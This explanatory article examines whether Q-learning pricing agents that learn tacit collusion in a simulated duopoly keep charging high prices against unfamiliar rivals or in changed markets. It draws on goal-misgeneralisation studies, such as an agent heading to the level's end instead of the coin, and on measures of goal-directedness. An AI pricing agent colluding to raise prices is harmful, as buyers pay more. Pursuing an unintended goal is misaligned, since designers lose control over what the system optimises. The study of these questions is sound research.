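# Whether collusive policies learned by pricing agents survive new rivals and changed markets

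## How pricing agents learn to charge high prices

Many sellers use software to set prices. Hotels and airlines have done so for decades, and petrol stations and online shops now do too. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a large scale. The program tries a price, records the profit and gradually shifts towards prices that have earned high profits.

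Economists and competition authorities worry that two pricing programs in the same market might both learn to charge well above the competitive price, without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call the human version tacit collusion. Competition law mostly leaves it alone because the law targets explicit agreements, and because most regulators think people can rarely keep prices high without talking to each other. If software can do so easily, tolerating tacit collusion could become expensive for buyers.

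Evidence from real markets is scarce, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works and high prices alone do not prove collusion. Researchers therefore build artificial markets in which learning programs ("agents") compete. The most widely used of these markets comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two agents set prices in a simulated duopoly and prices rose most of the way to the monopoly level. Researchers still use this market, often with small changes. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) keeps the demand side but uses a finer set of prices, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the same kind of market to compare older learning methods with language models. Nearly every test of whether collusion survives a change of rival or market starts from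 this set-up.

### A market with two sellers

In each round both firms set a price at the same moment. Each sells its own version of a product, and buyers can also walk away. The share of buyers who choose firm 1 follows the logit formula, a standard tool in empirical work on real industries:

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the quality of the product, which is 2 for both firms. The appeal of buying nothing is a₀, which is 0, so the last term equals 1. The parameter μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers. It is 0.25 in the baseline, and the products become perfect substitutes as μ approaches zero. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ in the round.

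The first of two benchmark prices is the competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round (the static Nash equilibrium). In this market it is about 1.473. At that price, (2 − 1.473)/0.25 is about 2.108, and e raised to that power is about 8.23. Each firm therefore sells 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1), or about 0.471, at a margin of 0.473, and earns 0.473 × 0.471, or about 0.223. The firms still make a healthy margin because some buyers prefer one product to the other and will pay a little more for it.

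The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.925. At that price, each firm sells about 0.365 and earns a profit of about 0.337. Buyers pay roughly 31% more than under competition, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6% to about 27%.

When both firms charge 1.925, either can earn more in a single round by undercutting the other. If one drops its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the formula gives a profit of about 0.41 in that round for the firm that cut its price and about 0.20 for the other, which is less than the other firm would earn under ordinary competition. Economists therefore expect high prices to last only if something keeps the firms from undercutting each other.

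Each agent chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, a range that runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. An agent's state is the information it has when it sets a price. In the baseline, this is only the two firms' prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. A policy specifies the price an agent sets in each state.

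### Two indices, not interchangeable

Researchers report how collusive an outcome is on one of two scales. The profit index takes the firms' average profit and expresses it as a share of the gap between competitive profit and monopoly profit:

profit index = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

A profit index of 0 means competitive profit, and 1 means full monopoly profit. The price index is calculated the same way from prices, so 0 is the competitive price of 1.473 and 1 is the monopoly price of 1.925.

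The two can differ a good deal. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same market, 100 pairs of agents settled at a mean price of 1.6461. That is 0.1732 above the competitive price, out of a gap of 0.4521, so the price index is 0.38. If both firms charged exactly 1.6461, each would earn about 0.288, and the profit index would be about 0.57. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and then flattens out as prices near the monopoly level, so the first part of a price rise brings most of the extra money. The formula gives these values when both firms charge the same steady price:

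| Price | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.646 | 0.288 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1.699 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

Small positive values of the profit index may reflect only rounding. The competitive price does not lie exactly on the grid, and two firms that both charge the next grid price above it score about 0.12, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

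### Learning by filling in a table

Each firm in the baseline market runs a Q-learning agent. Q-learning is among the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, and it relies on a table. Here the table has a row for each of the 225 states and a column for each of the 15 prices, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, that follows from charging that price in that state. The discount factor is 0.95, which means that profit in each round counts 95% as much as profit in the round before.

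After every round the agent changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the next state's row)

The 0.15 is the learning rate, the weight that new experience gets against old.

Calvano and colleagues set each starting value in the table to the discounted profit that its price would bring if the rival chose prices at random forever. With their parameters, the starting value is about 6.24 for a price of 1.62. The highest is about 6.28, for a price of 1.58. The starting values are the same in every row because a random rival's prices don't depend on last round's prices.

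In one example update, both firms charged 1.78 last round. This round the agent tries 1.62 while the rival stays at 1.78, and the agent earns 0.354 instead of the 0.322 it would have earned at 1.78. If the agent has never visited this cell or the next state's row, the old entry is 6.24 and the best entry in the next row is 6.28. The new entry is 0.85 × 6.24 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.28), or about 6.25, so the agent's estimate of the price cut's value rises slightly.

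Suppose instead that the same round comes much later in training. The rival has begun to respond to such cuts with low prices, and many poor rounds have lowered the best entry in the next row to 5.90 (a number chosen for illustration). With the same old entry of 6.24, the update now gives about 6.20. The entry fell even though the round's profit was the same as before. The agent can learn about profit lost after a price cut only through the best entry in the next row, and the table has no cell for the rival's plans or for an agreement.

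An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would never learn about most of the others. To avoid this, the agent picks a price at random in round t with probability exp(−βt), where β is 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the version that most later studies copy. Every choice is random at the start, about two thirds are random after 100,000 rounds, and fewer than 2% are after a million. Through random choices alone, the agent visits each cell about 20 times on average, which is enough to reduce the weight of the starting value to a few percent.

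Training stops when both agents' best prices in all 225 states have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds if that never happens. No theorem guarantees that the prices will settle, because the convergence proofs for Q-learning assume a stable environment, and each agent's environment here includes another agent that is also changing. In practice, nearly all runs settle. Each agent's policy is then to charge the price with the highest entry in its table for the current state. A fixed policy is one the agent uses after training, with learning and random exploration switched off.

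### What the agents end up charging

Calvano and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times and found an average profit index of 0.849, meaning that the agents earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could have made. The standard deviation across runs was 0.11, so the result does not come from a few extreme cases. It also does not depend much on the exact settings, since the average stayed between roughly 0.70 and 0.90 over a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds.

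Outcomes varied a lot around the average. Prices settled at constant levels in 64% of the runs, but both firms charged the same price in fewer than half of those. In the other 36%, prices repeated in a cycle, most often of two steps. A pair of agents with identical designs and costs can therefore reach quite different arrangements from run to run, depending on chance events in their shared history.

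Other groups reproduce the basic finding. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and report a price index of 0.668. Two firms that both held a steady price at that level would have a profit index of about 0.86, which is on the same scale as the earlier figure of 0.849.

There is some evidence that the agents' high prices are not simply a result of poor training. When Calvano and colleagues made the agents impatient by lowering the discount factor to 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16. When they removed the agents' memory of past prices, so that no agent could respond to a rival's cut, profits were also low, only slightly above what the coarse grid alone would produce. The same learning method therefore finds roughly competitive prices in settings where collusion makes no sense. The agents were also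 fairly good at responding to each other. In about half of the baseline runs, each policy was a best response to the other in the states the pair visited, and over all runs the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2% of the payoff.

### The forced price-cut test

To economists, collusion involves high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it worthwhile for each firm to keep its price up. High profits alone do not show that the agents have learned such a scheme, so Calvano and colleagues looked for one with a simple intervention, which later studies have repeated many times.

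Experimenters start with a trained pair of agents whose prices have settled. For one round, they force one agent to cut its price, typically to the price that would earn it the most in that round alone, while the other agent keeps following its learned policy. From the next round on, both agents follow their learned policies again, and the experimenters track both prices.

When one agent is forced to cut its price, its rival cuts too. Where both firms had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival's next price averaged roughly 1.54, about 13% lower, and hardly depended on the depth of the forced cut. The agent that had been forced to cut also priced low in that round, although its own policy was again setting its price. Both prices then climbed back to their original levels, usually within five to seven rounds.

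Over the whole episode, the forced price cut lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 per round. An agent that drops its price to 1.62 earns 0.354 for one round, a gain of about 0.03. If both firms then charge 1.54, each earns about 0.25, which is about 0.07 less per round than at 1.78, and the recovery takes several more rounds.

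People understandably read this as collusion, because when one firm undercuts, the other retaliates, which makes the undercutting unprofitable, and then both raise their prices again. Calvano and colleagues also noticed that after one firm was forced to make a small cut, both firms' prices fell below the level of that cut in the next round. They argued that a punishment could cause this further drop, but that prices simply drifting back to their long-run level should not.

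Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this reading. They obtained the same pattern, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, but they deny that it reveals a punishment scheme. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning may reach collusive equilibria, but only over periods too long to matter for the firm's objective. Both objections are compatible with high simulated prices. They concern what keeps those prices high and whether a real firm would ever see them.

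### Trained together, tested together

Another problem with this evidence is that, in the baseline experiment, the researchers measure the prices of the same two agents that learned together. The forced price-cut test disturbs the pair for one round, but the agent that responds still faces the rival it learned alongside in the same market.

At a middling setting of the learning parameters, such an agent typically needs about 850,000 rounds to settle. If prices change every five minutes, that is about eight years, and for much of that time the agent would charge real customers random prices. The same training takes a few seconds on a computer, so it makes sense for a firm to train the agent offline, in a simulation, before putting it on the market. But the competitor trains its own agent separately, so when the two compete, each faces a rival it did not train against.

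Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, made this objection systematic. Machine-learning researchers test a program on data not used in training, because it can fit the quirks of its training data and then do badly on anything new. Eschenbaum and colleagues observed that research on algorithmic collusion had skipped this step. In their framework, researchers should train a policy in one context and evaluate it in another. The new context may differ only in the random seed of the training run that produced the rival, or it may differ in the market itself, for instance in the parameters that determine profits.

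Lopes de Moraes and De Losso borrow a distinction from laboratory experiments with people, between subjects who keep the same partner throughout and subjects who meet strangers. If an agent has only ever faced its training partner, no measurement can show whether it has learned a collusive strategy that it would use against other rivals or whether the high price is a convention that exists only within that pair. Either could produce a profit index of 0.85 and the drop and recovery in prices after a forced cut.

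Calvano and his co-authors recognized this difficulty. They compared their agents with AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself and then beat human professionals. Nearly everything a program learns in a game like Go remains useful against a new opponent, because a strong position is strong against anyone. Pricing above the competitive level, by contrast, requires coordination, and different pairs may learn to coordinate in different ways. If an agent used to settling at 1.85 meets one used to settling at 1.70, each may treat the other's usual price as a departure from the arrangement it learned. Calvano and his co-authors later rematched their trained agents with new rivals, but they left learning switched on, so the policies began to change as soon as the new pairs met.

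Whether an agent keeps learning during a test affects what the test can show. If its policy is fixed and it still keeps prices high against a rival it never trained with, it must have learned something in training that is useful against new rivals. If it keeps learning, high prices may return only because the agent and its new rival have learned a new way to sustain them. An agent trained from scratch in a market with fluctuating demand, for example, is still in its training setting, however varied that setting is.

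## How a goal could be told apart from a trained habit

Suppose two trained agents both charge 1.78 every round. Several quite different policies could produce that price, but they would behave differently as soon as a new rival replaced one of the agents.

### Four accounts of the same high price

The policy may be a table of responses fitted to a single partner. It holds good replies to the prices that partner used to charge, including the low ones that followed a price cut, but its replies to other prices are left over from early training. Another, simpler possibility is a high-price habit, where the agent charges a high price whatever its rival does and looked collusive in training only because its partner charged a high price too.

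In two further accounts, the policy has something like a goal. A profit-seeker sets whatever prices earn it the most against its current rival, so it keeps its price high if the rival punishes price cuts and undercuts the rival if it doesn't. A collusion-seeker tries to restore high prices with any rival, raising its price as an invitation or lowering it as a punishment, even when another price would earn it more.

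"Goal" here has the weak sense used in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), where behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. The four accounts differ over how the agent would act in conditions that training did not include.

The goal-like part may also lie in the training process rather than the policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. One of its examples is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the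 pipe were wider. On this definition, the whole process of reinforcement learning is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy generally is not, because nothing in it changes after training.

The baseline pricing experiments fit that description well. The learning procedure responds to what high prices are worth, since it produced roughly competitive prices when the discount factor was low. A fixed policy could not have responded, because the discount factor appears only in the rule for updating the table, not in the finished policy's 225 prices. That rule also counts only the agent's own profit. If the procedure has a goal, it is profit, which the procedure pursues slowly, over hundreds of thousands of rounds, by producing response tables.

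### What each account predicts

The table lists what should happen to the agent's prices in seven tests. The policy is fixed in every test except resumed learning. "Reward withdrawn" means prices above the competitive level stop earning anything extra, for example because a regulator takes the surplus.

| Test | Response table | High-price habit | Profit-seeker | Collusion-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
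| Stranger | Meets unfamiliar states; prices may land anywhere on the grid | Own price stays high | High only if the stranger's replies make that pay | Tries to lead the stranger up, by invitation or punishment |
| Rival always at the monopoly price | Whatever the table holds for that price | Stays high | Undercuts in every round | Stays high |
| Rival that cooperates until undercut | High if the rival's prices are familiar; otherwise may undercut by accident | Stays high | Stays high, if patient | Stays high |
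| Small cost change | Old prices, unless the rival's new ones lead to unfamiliar states | Old price | Moves to the new most profitable price | Moves to the new joint-profit price and tries to bring the rival along |
| Entrant | Has no entries for a third price | Stays high and loses buyers | Works out its best price again, often a lower one | Tries to draw the entrant in, or punishes it |
| Resumed learning | High prices return about as slowly as in first training, if at all | Fades where undercutting pays | Changes little, because it already adapts | High prices return sooner than between untrained agents |
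| Reward withdrawn | No change | No change | Stops pricing high | Keeps pricing high |

These predictions assume that the agent can observe the change. Kenton and his co-authors make the same assumption about their firm, which adapts only if it is aware that its customers have changed. The baseline pricing agent sees only last round's prices, not its costs or profits. If a fixed policy of this kind continues unchanged after its reward has gone, that is therefore no evidence about its goals. One round of memory also gives the agent very little information about what sort of rival it faces. A policy would need a longer memory, or continued learning, to be much of a profit-seeker or collusion-seeker.

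Some tests distinguish the accounts better than others. Three of the four accounts predict the same high price against a rival that cooperates until undercut, even though that rival is a natural choice for an experimenter looking for collusion. A rival that never leaves the monopoly price singles out the profit-seeker, which should drop to about 1.66, but it cannot separate a collusion-seeker from a habit because both keep their prices unchanged. To separate those two, the experimenter would need a rival that starts low and raises its price only after the agent has punished it. The agent would then have to price low for a while to reach high prices, which an agent with only a habit of pricing high would never do.

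### Why neither collapse nor persistence settles the matter

A collapse in prices does not show that the agent never had a goal, because a competent profit-seeker may also cut its price when it meets a new rival. Suppose the rival charges 1.473 no matter what. An agent that stays at 1.925 earns about 0.118 a round, while one that cuts its price to 1.473 earns 0.223, so a competent profit-seeker would cut. The profit index then falls to 0, but a response table might produce the same result by responding poorly in states it never learned to handle. When Eschenbaum and his co-authors matched fixed policies with unfamiliar rivals, profits fell to roughly competitive levels, and they had to inspect the policies themselves before they could attribute the fall to overfitting.

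Persistence is no easier to interpret, because a habit persists too. In the clearest case from the same experiments, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents that could see only their own last price kept their profits almost unchanged when they played against strangers. Those agents could not have been responding to the strangers' prices, because they could not see them.

High profits also don't count as evidence when almost any choice of prices would earn them. Against a rival that always charges 1.925, each of the 15 prices on the baseline grid earns at least 0.31 a round, well above the competitive profit of 0.223, so an agent that chose among them at random would look successful. Eschenbaum and his co-authors found a similar problem on their own, wider grid, where two agents pricing at random earned more than competitive profits at the lowest cost levels.

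The experimenter has to compare the agent's price with the best price against the particular rival it faces, not just its profits with the cartel's.

### Losing the goal or losing the skill

A trained agent can fail in a new setting because it no longer does anything sensible, or because it skilfully pursues something other than what its designers rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the second kind of failure with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and often skipped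 the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

Pricing has the same ambiguity. An agent that tries to earn as much as possible and one that tries to keep both prices high can set the same price in every round with the training partner, and their prices differ only when the rival changes. The second agent, a collusion-seeker, would be an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the designers rewarded profit rather than high prices as such.

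Shah and his co-authors trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, it could follow a partner bot that took the right route. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that took a wrong route, the agent kept following and collecting penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than a random policy but steered around obstacles as well as before, so the researchers attribute to it the goal of following its partner. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they class as a loss of competence.

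Their definition is stricter than the everyday idea of an agent "wanting the wrong thing". The agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they take to mean that it would need little further tuning to perform well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other task. For pricing agents, the speed of re-learning is therefore evidence about competence. If two agents trained separately are paired, and their prices move around the grid without settling and take as many rounds to recover as the agents first needed to learn, they would seem to have lost a skill. I would need more than a low profit index to conclude that they had been pursuing something else.

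### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which optimises a function. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The response table and the high-price habit are devices in this sense.

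Langosco and colleagues tried the method on simulated routes through a small maze. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when the policy reliably went to where its target used to be, and 0.07 when the policy had memorised a single route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The researchers warn that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into the framework. This is a serious limit for pricing, where the best action depends on the rival. Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidental optimum, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

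MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given aim than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n prices, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), comes to:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(p | s)] + log n

π_β(p | s) = exp(β × U(p, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(p′, s)), with the sum over all n prices p′

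Here s is the state, p is the price the policy sets, and U(p, s) is the expected payoff under the proposed aim. The formula for π_β describes an imaginary optimiser that chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the best price more reliably as β grows. E is the average over the states that occur and the prices the policy sets in them. A random policy scores 0, and with two prices the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69.

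A market with two prices, Low (1.473) and High (1.925), is enough to try this out. The agent chooses a price once and keeps to it. A copying rival repeats last round's price for one round and then copies the agent forever. With the baseline demand formula and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's total discounted profit is:

| Situation | If the agent charges High | If the agent charges Low |
|---|---|---|
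| Copying rival, both charged High last round | 6.75 | 4.60 |
| Copying rival, both charged Low last round | 6.53 | 4.46 |
| Rival that always charges High | 6.75 | 7.36 |

Consider three policies: a habit of charging High, a profit-seeker, and a response table that repeats whatever both firms charged last round. If the copying rival is the training partner and prices have settled at High, all three charge High and get the maximum score of 0.69 for pursuing profit. An agent that charged High only 80% of the time would score 0.19. If the experimenter instead starts the market at High or Low with equal odds, the response table makes the better choice in one state and the worse choice in the other, so its score drops to almost 0, while the habit and the profit-seeker both still score 0.69.

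Those two get different scores only against the rival that always charges High, and only if scores can be negative. After a round at High, the habit and the response table charge High, while the profit-seeker charges Low. The basic measure gives all three 0.69, because a policy that reliably picks the worst price is as predictable as one that reliably picks the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a correction that makes the score negative for policies that do worse than random. With it, the habit and the response table score −0.69, and the profit-seeker still scores 0.69.

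A score from the training market alone would have missed all of this. MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the states that actually occur, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they spend their time in different states. They suggest that deliberate changes to the environment, like those Kenton's group uses, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. The score also depends on the choice of target. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same state gets a perfect score for "aiming" at its own actions, so a habit of charging 1.925 would look highly goal-directed towards charging 1.925.

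*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) places an agent's performance on a scale from 0, for a baseline that makes no use of its capabilities, to 1, for full use of them. The profit index has the same form but different endpoints, so the two can give very different scores. An agent that always charges 1.93 against a rival fixed at 1.925 has a profit index of almost exactly 1. It earns 0.334 a round, whereas random pricing on the baseline grid would earn 0.378 and the best price would earn 0.412. If random pricing is the baseline and the best price represents full use of the agent's capabilities, its score on the paper's scale is about −1.3.

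*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively because any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. It argues that looking inside the system does not avoid this problem, since someone still has to decide what the internal states mean. The two-price example partly supports the objection, as the scores depended on which aim, states and sign convention went into the calculation. The objection matters less when comparing named accounts, because one account only has to predict the agent's prices better than the others across several rivals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from behaviour and internal representations, and warns that success alone becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems grow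 more capable. Pricing tables are at least easy to examine internally, since an experimenter can read all 225 responses.

### Coordinating with a stranger

Two agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Researchers in zero-shot coordination study this problem in games where the players share a single reward. They look for a learning method whose agents, trained separately, can work together at their first meeting. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Some pairs learn to swerve left and others right. Each robot can avoid its own partner, but robots from different pairs crash about half the time.

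A game with ten levers shows how training might avoid this. Two players each pull a lever and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. If each training run settles on one of them at random, agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed training each agent with a partner whose interchangeable options, here the nine levers that pay 1, have been shuffled. The agents then can't coordinate on any one of the nine, so they learn to pull the lever that pays 0.9, and so will agents trained the same way in separate runs.

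The monopoly price is a little like that tenth lever, because anyone who knows the market can work it out. The way back to it after a price cut is much more arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a game with two levers and two rounds. Players who happen to match in the first round can be sure of matching in the second if both repeat their choice or both switch. The shuffling method allows either convention, but a player who repeats will never match one who switches. Two pricing agents could likewise agree on 1.925 and still fail to coordinate after the first price cut, if one expects one round of punishment and the other expects three.

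The comparison is limited because players in these games gain nothing by letting their partner down, whereas a firm can profit from undercutting. A profit-seeker is more like an agent in what the same literature calls ad hoc teamwork, which learns the best reply to a population of possible partners. In the lever game, such an agent would choose at random among the nine levers with a reward of 1, because its partners choose from those levers.

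Researchers also haven't settled how different a stranger should be. Treutlein and his co-authors propose letting designers share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether it is enough to pair agents that differ only in their random seed, or whether implementation details must vary too. For pricing agents, a rival from another run of the same program is the least different kind of stranger, and a competitor's software would probably differ in much more than its seed.

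## Fixed policies against rivals they did not train with

Two groups of researchers have switched off learning and paired pricing agents with the most similar kind of new rival, an agent from another run of the same program in the same market. In both experiments, most of the gain from collusion disappeared.

A firm that trains its agent offline may well use a fixed policy afterward. In the market experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, firms can use a Q-learning policy that stopped learning after training against other algorithms. The paper describes the policy as a tool that promotes collusion because it punishes price cuts and later forgives them. A firm would get that benefit only if the policy responded to new rivals as it had to the algorithms it trained against.

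### Training in one context and testing in another

Eschenbaum and colleagues define a context formally by treating the market as a game whose state has two parts, s = (k, s′). s′ changes from round to round as the firms set prices, while the context k stays the same for the whole game. The agents see last round's prices but not k. In these experiments, a context consists of a random seed and the firms' costs.

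Every policy carries a label for the context that produced it. Write b₁(k′) for the policy that firm 1's agent learned in context k′, and M₁ for firm 1's performance, which the researchers measure with the profit index. The usual experiment measures

M₁(b₁(k′), b₂(k′); k′)

where both policies come from k′ and compete in k′. The stranger test measures

M₁(b₁(k′), b₂(k″); k‴)

where the rival's policy comes from k″ and the two agents meet in a third context.

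The third context is necessary even when all three have the same costs, because the two training runs may have ended at different prices, leaving no obvious starting state for the new pair. The researchers therefore draw a random starting state and a new seed.

The notation distinguishes a change of rival, where only the seeds differ, from a change of market, where k‴ has different costs. If the agents keep learning in k‴, their policies no longer match their labels.

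The test covered eight versions of the market, with unit costs from 1.0 to 1.7. Eschenbaum and his co-authors raised product quality along with cost, so the competitive and monopoly prices rise but the profits at those prices stay the same. All eight versions use the same grid of 20 prices, from about 1.36 to 2.74. This grid is coarser than usual, with only about six prices between the competitive and monopoly levels in each version. An agent that sees both prices from the last round has 20 × 20 = 400 states.

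### Competitive profits with a stranger

With their training partners, the agents did about as well as those in earlier studies. The profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level, over 250 runs at each level. The pairs also showed the usual drop and recovery in the forced price-cut test.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then paired fixed policies from separate runs at the same cost level, and the collusion vanished. Average profits over the first 1,000 rounds were roughly competitive. Letting the agents play on until their prices settled made no difference.

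More rounds could hardly have helped, because fixed policies can't adapt to each other. With learning and exploration off, last round's two prices completely determine the next two. There are only 400 possible states, so within 400 rounds a pair must return to a state it has already visited, and from then on its prices repeat in the same cycle. By the end of the first 1,000 rounds, every pair has been repeating its cycle for at least 600.

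Passing the forced price-cut test with a training partner therefore did not predict how an agent would do against a rival it had not trained with, even if that rival came from a pair that had also passed.

### Two thousand rematchings

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested agents against rivals they had not trained with, using the standard 15-price grid and many more pairs. After two million rounds of training, they fixed the policies of all 1,024 pairs and drew 2,000 random matchings between agents from different runs. For each matching, they calculated the average long-run price across all 225 possible starting states.

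The mean price index fell by 80%, from 0.669 between training partners to 0.134 between agents that had not trained together. This corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.775 to about 1.53, where the competitive price is 1.473. In 7.4% of the matchings, the average price was below the competitive level.

When the researchers followed stranger pairs round by round, some prices sat at the bottom of the grid, about 1.43, and the rest were spread over a wide band above it, so the average of 1.53 does not describe a typical pair. They also repeated the forced price-cut test on stranger pairs. The cut was not visible in the results because the agents had no steady high price to return to, and prices varied too much for one more low price to stand out.

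Mismatched price levels, which could lead one agent to treat the other's usual price as a price cut, cannot be the main cause of this result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked at matchings between agents whose training pairs had settled at the same price, and the mean index was 0.138, practically the same as for all strangers.

Suppose two pairs each trained to a steady price of 1.78 for both firms. All four agents must then charge 1.78 whenever both firms charged 1.78 in the previous round, because otherwise their own pairs would not have stayed there. If the experimenter takes one agent from each pair and starts both at 1.78, they will also stay there forever. The shared price therefore survives the rematching, but only for pairs that start there or happen to reach it. The average over all 225 starting states is only 0.138, so most of the other starts evidently lead somewhere else, because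 the rematched agents have no common way back to the high price.

A habit of charging high prices cannot explain these results, because an agent with that habit would keep charging about 1.78 against any rival. It is harder to rule out that both agents are seeking profit. Two such agents might end up near the competitive price if neither expected the other to reward it for keeping its price high, although they would have no reason to settle below the competitive price. Profit-seeking is easier to recognise against rivals that follow a simple known rule, because the most profitable price against them is easy to work out.

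### What random pricing would score

An agent that had learned nothing and chose uniformly at random among the 15 prices on the standard grid would average about 0.50 on the price index, where 0 means competitive pricing. This is because the grid is centred on about 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Agents that did not train together score far lower, at 0.134. Their trained policies still favour low prices, rather than random ones, when the rival is unfamiliar. The starting values in the Q-tables may be part of the reason. With the usual starting values, an agent charges about 1.58, or 0.24 on the price index, when it uses a row that has never changed. The agents in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, which use a finer grid, also begin training at a price a quarter of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Two untrained agents would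 therefore charge more, on average, than two fully trained agents that had not trained together.

Random pricing scores above 0.40 on the price index. A score of 0.40 between agents that had not trained together would therefore not have shown that more than half of the collusion survived, even though training partners score 0.67.

Random pricing scores lower on the profit index than on the price index, because the two firms rarely choose high prices at the same time and the one charging more loses customers. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the profit index of uniformly random pricing in this market at 0.40, and *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* puts it at 0.38. If both firms charged a steady 1.70, they would have the same price index as the random pair but a profit index of 0.71.

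Eschenbaum and colleagues use a much wider price grid, on which the profit index for random pricing depends heavily on cost. In the cheapest market, where a unit costs 1.0, two agents that price at random earn 13% more than the competitive profit, for an index of about 0.26. In the most expensive market, where a unit costs 1.7, a quarter of the grid lies below cost, and random pricing earns 73% less than the competitive profit, for an index of about −1.4. A roughly competitive profit is therefore worse than random pricing would earn in the cheapest market but far better than it would earn in the most expensive one. When the policies faced unfamiliar rivals in the most expensive market, they no longer sustained the high price, but they evidently still avoided most of the prices below cost.

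### Rivals that follow a script

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also had each of their 2,048 agents play nine scripted rivals, including one that always charges the competitive price, one that always charges the monopoly price, and one that punishes undercutting. No rival, cooperative or not, brought back the high prices of training. The price index averaged 0.155 across all nine, with a standard deviation of 0.173. Averages for individual rivals ranged from 0.12 against the constant competitive price to 0.22 against the constant monopoly price.

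These figures must describe the trained agent's own price, not the average of the two firms' prices. A rival charging the monopoly price has an index of 1, so the average would be at least about 0.45 even if the trained agent always chose the lowest price on the grid.

The demand formula gives the most profitable price against these two constant rivals. The table compares that price with the average the agents charged and with the price they would have charged from habit, all on the price index.

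| Scripted rival | Most profitable price | Habit of charging the training price | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always competitive (1.473) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Always monopoly (1.925) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The agents charged 0.10 more when the rival's price was high, only about a quarter of the increase a profit-seeking agent would have made. An agent seeking to collude would have stayed at the monopoly price.

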